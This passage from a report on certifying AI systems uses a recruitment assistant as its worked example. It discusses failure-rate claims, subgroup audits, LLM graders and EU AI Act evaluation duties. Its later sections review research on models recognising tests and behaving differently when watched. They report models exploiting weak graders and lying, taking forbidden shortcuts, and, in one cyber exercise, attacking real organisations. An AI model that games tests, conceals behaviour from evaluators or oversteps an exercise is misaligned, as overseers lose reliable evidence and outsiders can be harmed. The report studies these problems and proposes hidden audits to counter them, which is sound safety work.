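The full definition adds a confidence level for monitoring after the claim is issued, and the set of decision rules the system may follow. The claim lapses if monitoring raises an alarm, the configuration no longer matches the one the claim covers, or the claim reaches its expiry point. The employer then has to switch to the fallback. Setting the validity period as a number of applications makes sense for a product whose use varies, but a calendar limit would also be wise, because applicants' habits change even at an employer that rarely hires.

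The paper calls conformance "a distribution, not a property" because the failure rate depends on the mix. deVadoss points out that the AI Act's conformity assessment does not specify the confidence at which a claim holds, or what fraction of certified systems may be unacceptable. A provider could add both to its declared accuracy figures without a change in the law.

Naming the fallback is useful because it makes people ask how good the fallback is. Recruiters who read 500 CVs by hand also miss strong applicants. If they miss 8% of them, switching off an assistant whose miss rate has drifted to 6% would leave applicants worse off. The certifier should therefore ask for the fallback's failure rate as well.

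### When the declared mix is wrong

The mix is the easiest part of the claim to get wrong. Before launch the firm has no traffic and has to guess. It also has an interest in guessing high on plain CVs. deVadoss proves a limit on how far a wrong mix can mislead:

error in the failure rate ≤ (share of use assigned to the wrong context) × (worst context's failure rate − best context's failure rate)

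The share assigned to the wrong context is half the sum of the differences between the declared and actual shares. If the agency relied on the bank's mix, the differences would be 30, 15 and 15 percentage points, so the misassigned share would be 30%. Failure rates in the worst and best contexts differ by 19 points, so the error is at most 0.30 × 19 = 5.7 points. The actual error is 3.3 points, because half of the misassigned CVs are AI-polished ones, which fail much less often than two-column ones.

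The bank can use the same formula to calculate how much change it can tolerate. Its rate of 2.4% is 2.6 points below the limit, and 2.6 divided by 19 is about 0.137. The rate therefore stays below 5% as long as no more than 13% of the bank's use has moved to other contexts, whichever contexts those are. A certificate could state this allowance, and the employer could check it by counting layouts. The certifier should calculate the allowance from upper bounds on the rates, because the true rates are unknown.

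A regulator could also penalise false declarations. In deVadoss's scheme, the regulator compares the declared mix with actual traffic and charges a penalty based on the squared differences. The paper includes a simulation of this scheme in 500 markets, each with eight contexts, where failure rates range from 1% to 12%. In 421 of the markets, the true overall rate exceeds the 5% limit, so the system should not pass. The simulated firm chooses the most profitable declaration.

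With no penalty, firms in those 421 markets obtained an unsupported certificate with an average probability of 0.457. This fell to 0.012 at a penalty weight of 5 and to 0.002 at a weight of 10, the same as for honest declarations. Some firms still exaggerated slightly at the highest weights, because the small gain exceeded the even smaller penalty, but these exaggerations had little effect.

Suppose a firm declares the bank's mix when its customers' applications look like the agency's. The squared differences add up to 0.135, so with a weight of 10 the lie costs 1.35 times the value of the certificate. But an honest firm with the agency's shares would also face a charge, of 6.2 times the certificate's value, because no single application ever matches a whole mix. Real firms would decline to apply on those terms, which the simulated firms could not do, so a real scheme would have to refund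 the part of the charge that an honest firm cannot avoid.

All five studies in the paper are simulations with no language model, real employer or real regulator, and deVadoss designed them after drafting the theorems they illustrate. They show how large the effects are under the chosen assumptions. The scheme also requires someone other than the firm, perhaps the cloud company that hosts the assistant, to see the actual traffic. Where that is possible, an auditor could instead draw the test cases from ordinary use, which would make the test harder for a model to recognise.

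### Why an average says little about a small group

Suppose 1% of applicants mention a disability in their CVs, and the assistant's failure rate is 15% for them and 2% for everyone else. The overall failure rate is 2.13%. In the corresponding simulation by deVadoss, a 400-case audit with a 5% limit passes such a system 85% of the time. The audit includes four people from the group on average, and at a 15% failure rate most samples of four contain at most one failure.

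A bigger audit makes this worse. With 1,600 cases the system passes practically every time, because its average is well within the limit and the larger sample measures the average more precisely.

A separate guarantee for the group requires a separate test. That test must include 312 members of the group to give a system that treats them acceptably an 80% chance of passing. Only one in a hundred applicants belongs to the group, so an auditor who takes applicants as they come needs about 312 ÷ 0.01 = 31,200 cases.

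The sample has to be a hundred times larger only if the tester takes applicants as they come. A tester who can choose may instead collect or write 312 CVs for the group and test them alongside the general sample. This is quite feasible for the recruitment assistant, provided the invented CVs resemble real ones. It is much harder when the test needs real outcomes, as in medicine. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models across 78 patient groups, estimated that detecting a gap of 0.05 between groups on its fairness measure would take roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of the groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

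Comparing two groups takes far more data than setting an upper limit for one. According to Kaur, showing that one model's harm rate is half another's (0.5% against 1%) takes about 3,700 prompts per model, while 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1%. A certificate that promises "no group fails more than 5% of the time" therefore needs less test data than one that promises "all groups fail equally often".

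Even the less demanding promise becomes harder to certify as the number of groups grows. If an assistant that treats all ten groups acceptably has an 80% chance of passing each group's test, it will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. The certifier needs larger samples for each group, or a short list of groups chosen before it sees any results.

The FIDO Alliance offers an optional check of whether wrong rejection rates differ by age, gender and skin tone. Because each group may contain only about 50 people, it sets the limit for groups at 6% rather than the general 5%, so that chance alone will rarely make a group look different. People who give their gender as "other" are too few for the laboratory to analyse.

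*NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median, and divides it by the rate of the highest-scoring group. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and publish the group's size and scoring rate.

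The publication duty is sensible, but 2% is the wrong kind of threshold because the number of people in a group matters, not their share. In an audit of 200,000 applicants, a group of 1.9% has 3,800 members, which is plenty for a useful result. In an audit of 500, a group of 3% has 15, and the auditor must calculate a ratio that means almost nothing. The city also allows audits to pool data from several employers, which makes the groups larger, but the pooled mix of contexts may not match that of any employer that relies on the audit.

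When a group is too small to test reliably, the result should be recorded as "unresolved". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same unfair gap in groups of different sizes. The test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. Reporting "no significant difference" for the group of 5 would therefore look reassuring but provide almost no information. For such groups, the paper recommends examining the decision procedure, including which features it uses and how a protected characteristic could affect the outcome. For example, an assessor of the recruitment assistant might check whether its instructions penalise gaps in employment, which would disadvantage people who have had long illnesses.

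### Where a stated failure rate misleads

Attackers choose their inputs, so their share of use and their success rate can both rise suddenly. The FIDO Alliance warns that its false-acceptance rate does not cover dedicated attacks, and it tests those separately with 14 kinds of fake, such as copies of a face or finger. At the strictest level, a certified device that accepts only 1 in 10,000 strangers who make no effort to fool it may still accept up to 7% of attempts with each kind of fake.

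A certifier of the recruitment assistant should likewise report results for CVs with hidden instructions separately, not include them in the average. Kaur points out that a human attacker who tries a hundred tricks, each building on the last, has run only one trial. Kaur would also have the attackers practise on a system known to be vulnerable. Their failure to break the assistant is good evidence if they break the vulnerable system nine times out of ten and a sound one only one time in ten, but very weak evidence if they succeed about equally often against both.

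When test cases are correlated, a large test can provide much less information than its number of cases suggests. Suppose the firm invents 40 candidates and writes ten versions of each one's CV, making 400 cases. If the assistant misjudges one version, it will tend to misjudge the others. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. The 400 cases provide about as much information as 211 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about as much as 44 if it is 0.9.

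Correlations within a cluster can be high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged almost 0.9 across 30 models, so thousands of questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Applicants for one vacancy also form a cluster, because the assistant assesses them all against the same text. Four hundred applicants spread over 200 vacancies therefore make a much better sample than 400 applicants for one job.

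The unit counted also has to match the unit in the claim. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, after sampling five responses to each. This supports a failure rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Nazeri and colleagues instead sampled a single prompt many times and saw no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher one. Their bounds are rigorous, but each applies only to that prompt at one randomness setting.

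Errors by the grader can distort the rate in either direction. Firms increasingly use one AI model to judge another's output. If the judge misses 40% of failures and raises no false alarms, a true failure rate of 8% looks like 4.8% and slips under a 5% limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this. People label a small sample, which shows how often the judge catches real failures (its true positive rate) and how often it flags good outputs (its false positive rate). The limit on the judge's count then becomes:

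adjusted limit = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × original limit

If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, a 5% limit on the true failure rate becomes an 8.75% limit on the share of outputs the judge flags. The method then lowers this second limit to allow for uncertainty in the 80% and 5% estimates. With only 100 human-labelled outputs, five of them failures, the limit falls to about 4.9%. The judge would flag about 5% of a flawless system's outputs, so even that system would usually fail the test.

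With 2,000 labels the limit would be a workable 7.8%, but a certifier with that many human labels could use them directly, since deVadoss's test needs only 400. Feng and colleagues find that a judge helps only if it is accurate enough. For a low failure limit, that probably means very few false alarms. It is often better to choose a requirement that a program can check without a judge, such as whether an applicant stays in the top 30.

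The formula at the start of this section covers only the listed contexts. If applicants start sending video CVs next year, the sum will leave out any failures on them. Kaur shows that a test with no failures on one set of inputs puts no limit on failures with a different set, unless there is some reason to think the model behaves similarly on both. One cautious method is to reserve a share of applications for unlisted contexts and count all of them as failures. If the bank reserves 2%, its failure rate rises from 2.4% to about 4.4%, which still meets the limit. The employer then has to track how many applications fit none of the listed contexts.

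Ordinary testing can't reliably detect rare, severe harms. Suppose the assistant also wrote a short reason for each score, and once in 10,000 applications it invented a criminal conviction. Over a million applications, that would be 100 people. A test of 520 cases would find no invented convictions about 95% of the time. If the true rate were half as high, it would find none about 97% of the time, so finding none barely helps distinguish the two rates. An average also counts an invented conviction the same as a drop from 30th place to 31st.

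Researchers can study such events without waiting for them to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, and use the highest values to forecast the model's behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful outputs and uses rare-event statistics to estimate how often they would occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes such estimates for 12 models that it pushes into consuming extreme amounts of computing resources.

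These methods are good for finding problems before release, but they are weaker grounds for a certificate. A forecast relies on a trend continuing, and the estimates for the 12 models hold only for a chosen distribution of prompts. Nazeri and colleagues can prove a minimum rate for a harm, which could justify refusing a certificate but never granting one.

For harms this rare, Kaur would have the developer state that tests without failures cannot certify their absence, and name the other evidence it relies on. For example, the recruitment firm could add an ordinary program that blocks any mention of a conviction unless the word appears in the CV. An assessor can read that program line by line.

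## When the model behaves differently because it is being tested

A stated failure rate is reliable only if the recruitment assistant treats an application the same way in a test as it would at work. If it behaves better in the test, the stated rate is too low, and if it behaves worse, the firm may lose a certificate it deserved.

A model can recognise a test, say so, and act differently because of it, but only the change in behaviour directly biases the result. A model that scores job applicants more evenly than usual because it recognises a test biases the result even if it never mentions the test, while one that writes "this looks like a test" and then scores as usual does not. The bias can go either way, because a model may take more care if it infers that it is being graded, or less if it infers that the people in the exercise aren't real.

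### How well models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure whether a model recognises a test by showing it the record of a conversation and asking where the conversation came from. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark from September, with 746 such records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the exchange probably came from a test suite. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

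The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

These figures are closer to a ceiling than to a typical rate. A model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted, and even a model that succeeds when asked may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues also have to assume that models answer such questions honestly, which nobody has established.

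The choice of real-use records matters. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike, and the identity of the model that wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. An assessor should therefore compare tests of an assistant with real records from the same assistant, rather than with whatever chat logs are easy to get.

Smaller open models are worse at recognising tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them on 500 chat records. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. Much of this ability was sensitivity to layout. On prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, such as real requests that looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622 and some models that had looked capable dropped to chance. This is fairly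 good news for testers, because they can change the layout of a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026), it built a realistic simulation of a coding assistant and ran it on tasks that its staff had given to a real one. Models then compared the simulated sessions with real ones. The best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and most did worse than chance. But when the same simulation included a chance to sabotage safety research, every model tested judged the sessions more test-like than real ones.

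The setting no longer showed that the model was being tested, but the task still did. Souly and colleagues point out that this need not invalidate a result. If the same tasks occur in real use, the model will presumably be just as likely to treat them as tests there. The problem is with tasks that almost never occur in real use.

The recruitment assistant is relatively easy to test without the model detecting it, because the assistant's normal job is to score CVs against vacancies. According to the firm's description, the assistant has no memory between applications, so the model cannot see that two CVs differ only in the name. Invented CVs might still be recognisable by their stock names, tidy dates and non-existent employers, but the assessor can avoid most of these signs by starting from real CVs.

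### What a model says about it

Evaluators can easily count how often a model says it suspects it is being tested. In the April case study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The tests were different, so the rise from 36% to 96% is not a measured trend, though it fits the finding that newer models recognise tests better.

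At a rate of 96%, the model did not suspect a test in only about four of every 100 cases, which gives testers almost nothing to compare when checking whether suspicion changed its behaviour. Testers also need to know the rate in real use. A model that raises the possibility of a test in 96% of tests might also raise it in 90% of ordinary jobs, and testers could then learn very little about the tests from its suspicion.

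A model may also detect that it is being tested without saying so, and an assessor who counts suspicious remarks will miss this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely correlated with what the model wrote from one prompt to the next.

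A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Whether the model acts differently

The most direct experiments add a note to the prompt and count refusals. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Refusals of harmful requests rose in every model and every language. The average rise was 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, so an assessor cannot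 measure the effect in English and assume it is the same size in other languages.

Nayan and colleagues found less consistent effects. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests in the original wording and in four altered framings. Of the 140 comparisons with the original wording, 21 showed a significant change, though a cruder grader that looked for keywords found only one. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one small model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18% to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%.

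If "this is a test" and "this is real" both make models more careful, part of the effect must come from any reminder of the stakes. Garg and colleagues controlled for a similar effect by comparing two notes that both said the firm logged responses. One note also said that an AI safety team reviewed them, and that addition alone raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points. This is a better estimate than the 13.8 of how a safety review affects these models, although a review is not the same as an announced test.

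Telling a model that it is being tested is also an imperfect substitute for the model recognising a test on its own, because evaluators seldom do this in real tests. Doing so shows how the model behaves when told, but not whether it would have realised without being told.

Until recently, the strongest commercial models seemed to ignore notes in the prompt saying that they were being tested, but that may be changing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task built to tempt a model into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which was 57% without it and 53% with it.

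This was a few days' work on one task, and the post calls its results very tentative. A second observation in it may matter more to certifiers. Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The post's provisional judgement is that, outside obvious traps, Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. A certifier who used only the traps would have rated Fable 5.2 as much less likely to cheat than Opus 5.5.

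Anthropic's own figures suggest that awareness of being tested affects its models' behaviour, but they don't show by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of being tested to a substantive choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post rightly objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the change. The audit results greatly overstate how well the model behaves if it made a better choice in all of those transcripts, but barely do so if it only phrased a refusal differently.

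Garg and colleagues cite two other studies that found little change in behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that voiced suspicion had a limited effect on what models did. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report something similar for agents in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing substantially raised or lowered success rates, depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

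This partly reconciles the evidence. The notes that changed behaviour most clearly, in the refusal experiment and in the shortcut task, also revealed what the tester was looking for. A model's behaviour seems to depend less on signs that it is being tested than on signs of what the test rewards. The recruitment assistant's assessor should therefore worry less about whether the model can detect a test than about whether it can detect that the test is about fairness.

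### When the test makes a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with real use. In their tests, an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task, and they record whether it responds safely. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in production, the opposite of what most people would expect. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite the warning.

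A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so we cannot assume that it would have behaved well had it known the people were real. They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model reasons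 that everything is simulated.

For certification, a failure seems to be more reliable evidence than a pass when the system recognises that it is being tested. Failures in a recognised test may overstate how often the system fails in real use, as OpenAI's comparison suggests, but that error is on the side of caution, and the firm can correct it with records of real use. If the system passes only because it recognised the test, nobody has a reason to investigate further.

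### An assessment that an evaluator declined to give

At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, because the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Heidari and colleagues describe the case without naming the evaluator or the model, citing page 118 of a 2026 Anthropic publication.

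The evaluator was right to decline and did not need to show that the model had behaved differently. An alignment assessment is a judgement about what a model will do when nobody is testing it, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same way during tests. Frequent suspicion of being tested removes the usual reason for that assumption, although it does not prove that behaviour changed, as the studies that found little effect show.

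The evaluator could still have made a smaller claim by reporting what the model did in each test and how often it said it suspected a test, and leaving others to draw conclusions. One argument against even this is that readers tend to treat a list of passed tests from an independent body as confirmation that the model is safe. It also matters whether the developer publishes the evaluator's refusal, because readers would see a favourable selection if developers reported only completed assessments.

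### More realistic tests

If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the natural remedy is a test it cannot tell from real work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make automated audits more realistic. In these audits, one model plays the user and the surrounding software while another is tested. Before each move, the auditing model wrote a draft, a copy of the tested model criticised whatever looked artificial, the auditing model revised the draft, and the copy chose the most lifelike version.

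They then showed the tested model pairs of records, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit record half the time.

| Tested model | Audit judged more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

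The method helps with every model, but all remain far from 50%. It helps least, in percentage points, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A second method placed the tested model inside the real software of a coding assistant. On coding tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8 only from 2% to 3%.

Making the audits more realistic also made them drift from what they were meant to test. The drift was greatest with GPT-5.5, where only 9% of criticisms took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The revised audits also found different faults. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but went along with harm embedded in routine work. This is a useful discovery, but it means that results from before and after the change do not measure the same thing. An assessor who makes a test more realistic has to check afterwards that it still tests the requirement in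 the certificate.

Realistic tests are much easier to create for the recruitment assistant. The assessor can take real applications, change only the name or the layout, and run the copies through the same software with the same vacancy text. Recruiters should not see the copies, because an extra candidate could push a real one down the list.

### Comparing tests with records of use

Even a realistic test may not predict how a model behaves in production. An assessor can check by measuring the same failure in both settings. Hsu and Arnesen define the gap as the difference between performance on an evaluation and performance on comparable decisions in production, and OpenAI has begun to track it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training and deployment alongside fixed tests, which suggests that the company does not rely on the tests alone.

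A comparison of the model's failure rates in testing and in use is fair only if the assessor compares them within each context or weights both sets of results by the same mix of contexts. Any remaining gap may come from the model recognising that it is being tested, or from a difference between the cases that nobody recorded. The cause hardly matters for a certificate, because either way the test does not predict the failure rate in use.

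An assessor needs roughly 1,500 cases from tests and 1,500 from use to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% failure rate in tests from a 5% rate in use. A large employer might supply that many from a few vacancies that attract many applicants. A firm that has not yet sold its product has no records of use, but it could arrange a trial in which the assistant scores real applications while recruiters decide without seeing the scores.

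### Audits drawn secretly from ordinary use

The strongest remedy is to audit real cases instead of separate test cases. deVadoss proposes that the auditor choose at random, in advance, which upcoming cases to examine, and tell nobody which they are. For the recruitment assistant, this might mean 400 of the next 20,000 applications.

The auditor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which keeps the contents secret and prevents the auditor from changing them later. The assistant then processes all 20,000 applications as usual. Afterwards, independent graders judge the 400 results, and the auditor reveals the list so that anyone can check that these were the cases chosen at the start. The model cannot behave differently for the audit because nothing distinguishes the audited applications from the others when it processes them.

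The model may still behave better because any application might be in the audit sample. If so, every applicant benefits, and the audit correctly records the improvement.

To show what secrecy is worth, deVadoss compares this with an ordinary audit that a system can recognise. Let p be the true failure rate, d the share of audit cases that the system recognises, and e the proportion by which its failures fall when it does. The failure rate that the audit sees is then:

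p × (1 − d × e)

In the simulation e is 0.6, so a system fails 60% less often on cases it recognises as part of an audit. A system with a true failure rate of 6% that recognises every audit case therefore shows a rate of 6% × 0.4 = 2.4%. The simulation uses the earlier test with a 5% limit, which allows at most 11 failures in 400 cases. All three systems in the table have true failure rates above the limit and should fail the test.

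| True failure rate | Wrongly passed if the system recognises every audit case | If it recognises half | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 74.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 37.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The 74.3% matches the assistant's chance of passing at the bank, where the true rate really was 2.4%, because the audit cannot distinguish the two systems. A larger sample makes this worse, because it reduces the risk of failing by bad luck for a bad system that recognises the audit as well as for a good one.

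The first column shows a bad case, not a forecast. The simulation used no real model, and deVadoss chose the figure of 60% without measuring it. Models also do not recognise tests perfectly. If the model recognises half the cases, the chance of a wrongful pass drops to 8.7%, which is still more than 40 times the figure for the hidden audit. The proposed next study would deliberately leak the audit list to a real software agent and measure whether its results differ between the two kinds of audit.

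The accreditor can also use the same sample to check earlier evaluators. If one reported 2.4% from laboratory tests of the assistant and the hidden audit finds 6%, the difference is evidence about that evaluator's methods.

### What a hidden audit requires

Somebody has to decide afterwards whether each sampled result was a failure. If the firm decides, it can undo the scheme by grading leniently, and deVadoss concedes that statistics cannot solve this problem. The graders must be independent of the firm, and the system must not be able to detect the grading while it is still processing applications. For the top-30 requirement, experienced recruiters could read the sampled applications without seeing the assistant's scores and say which applicants belonged near the top. They would disagree fairly often, so the assessor should have two recruiters read each application and report how often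 they agreed.

Privacy is harder to protect, because each sampled CV comes from someone applying for a job. Since grading takes place after the assistant has processed the original, the graders can work from a copy without the name, address or photograph, and removing these details cannot affect the assistant's result. The employer can also tell all applicants that someone may reread their application to check the software, without saying whose applications were sampled. Failure rates by ethnicity or disability remain difficult to calculate, since Article 4a seems to keep such data from outside graders. The employer might have to calculate those rates itself under the auditor's instructions.

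A hidden audit also needs a system that is already in use. For a first certificate, the nearest substitute is the trial with real applications, and the certificate should record that its result came from that trial. The result can also go out of date if the assistant changes who applies. Once applicants learn that it favours a certain style of CV, they will start sending CVs in that style.

### Harms too rare or too grave to wait for

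A hidden audit of 400 applications would have only about a 4% chance of including a harm that occurs once in 10,000, such as the invented criminal conviction. Other harms are too serious to wait for in real use. To find out whether an agent would attack a hospital's network, an assessor has to stage the opportunity, and models are best at recognising staged opportunities of that kind. In the April case study, AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but it warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

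Connecting such tests to the outside world to make them more realistic is not a solution, because the model could then affect outsiders. It did so in the July incident through an open internet connection, which Anthropic notes AISI no longer provides as standard. For now, the evidence on grave harms will therefore consist of staged tests that the model probably recognises. This makes safeguards that do not depend on the model's behaviour more valuable. For example, a filter that blocks a connection works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.

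### What an assessor may say when recognition is common

An assessor may always report what happened in a test: the configuration, the number of cases, the failures, how well the model could distinguish the cases from real ones when asked, and how often its output suggested that it was being tested. The report should include failures whether or not the model recognised the test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores alongside safety results, and a certifier can reasonably require both.

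A claim about ordinary use needs further evidence, ideally from a hidden audit or a measured comparison with real records. If a comparison exists but the size of the gap is uncertain, the assessor can tighten the test limit to allow for it. Suppose the assessor estimates from the records that failures are at most 60% rarer in tests than in use. A limit of 5% in use then becomes 2% in the test, and at the same confidence the assistant may fail at most 2 of 400 cases instead of 11. An assistant that fails 1% of test cases would pass only about 24% of the time, so the firm would want a longer test or better records. The allowance must come from data on this assistant, because published effects range from zero to tens of percentage points and go in both directions.

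If the assessor has neither kind of evidence, they can only make claims about the model's behaviour under the test conditions. This limit should seldom be necessary for the recruitment assistant, because realistic cases are easy to produce and real ones are plentiful. But if a requirement such as "will not sabotage its operator's work" has been tested only in staged scenes, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them, the assessor should publish the results and decline to certify.

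## What third-party auditors can attest about general-purpose models

The developer of the language model inside the recruitment assistant could not get a CE marking for it. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model on its own is not a system, so the Act provides neither an assessment nor a notified body for it. The developer still has other duties, and outside evaluators now test some leading models before release. The recruitment firm may want to rely on their reports, since it cannot examine the model in much depth itself.

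### The developer's duties

The Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and tell the firms that build on a model what it can and cannot do. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

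A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may also show compliance by other appropriate methods. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, overstates the Code's effect when it says that signing brings that presumption. The paper also reports that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

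Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must test their own models and also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if the developer cannot find any after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few evaluators exist.

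Under the Code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, evaluators are independent if they have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reach their conclusions free of its control. A fee from the developer need not create dependence, but the definition doesn't specify what share of an evaluator's income would. Presumably 2% would be acceptable and half would not.

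When developers assess risk, the Code's glossary also defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards and any version in wide use. An outside test of one version therefore covers only part of what the Code calls the model.

The public sees little of what evaluators report. Developers publish summaries of their own reports on each model only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. This measure does not require them to publish the evaluator's report.

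### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and access to a model, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

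The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for these evaluations, took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access the developer's employees have. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This matters because a developer that could see the test questions could train the next version on them.

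The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. A strict exclusion would be hard to apply, since Brundage and colleagues estimate the specialised workforce at only a few hundred people, and the most experienced evaluators gained their experience by working with developers.

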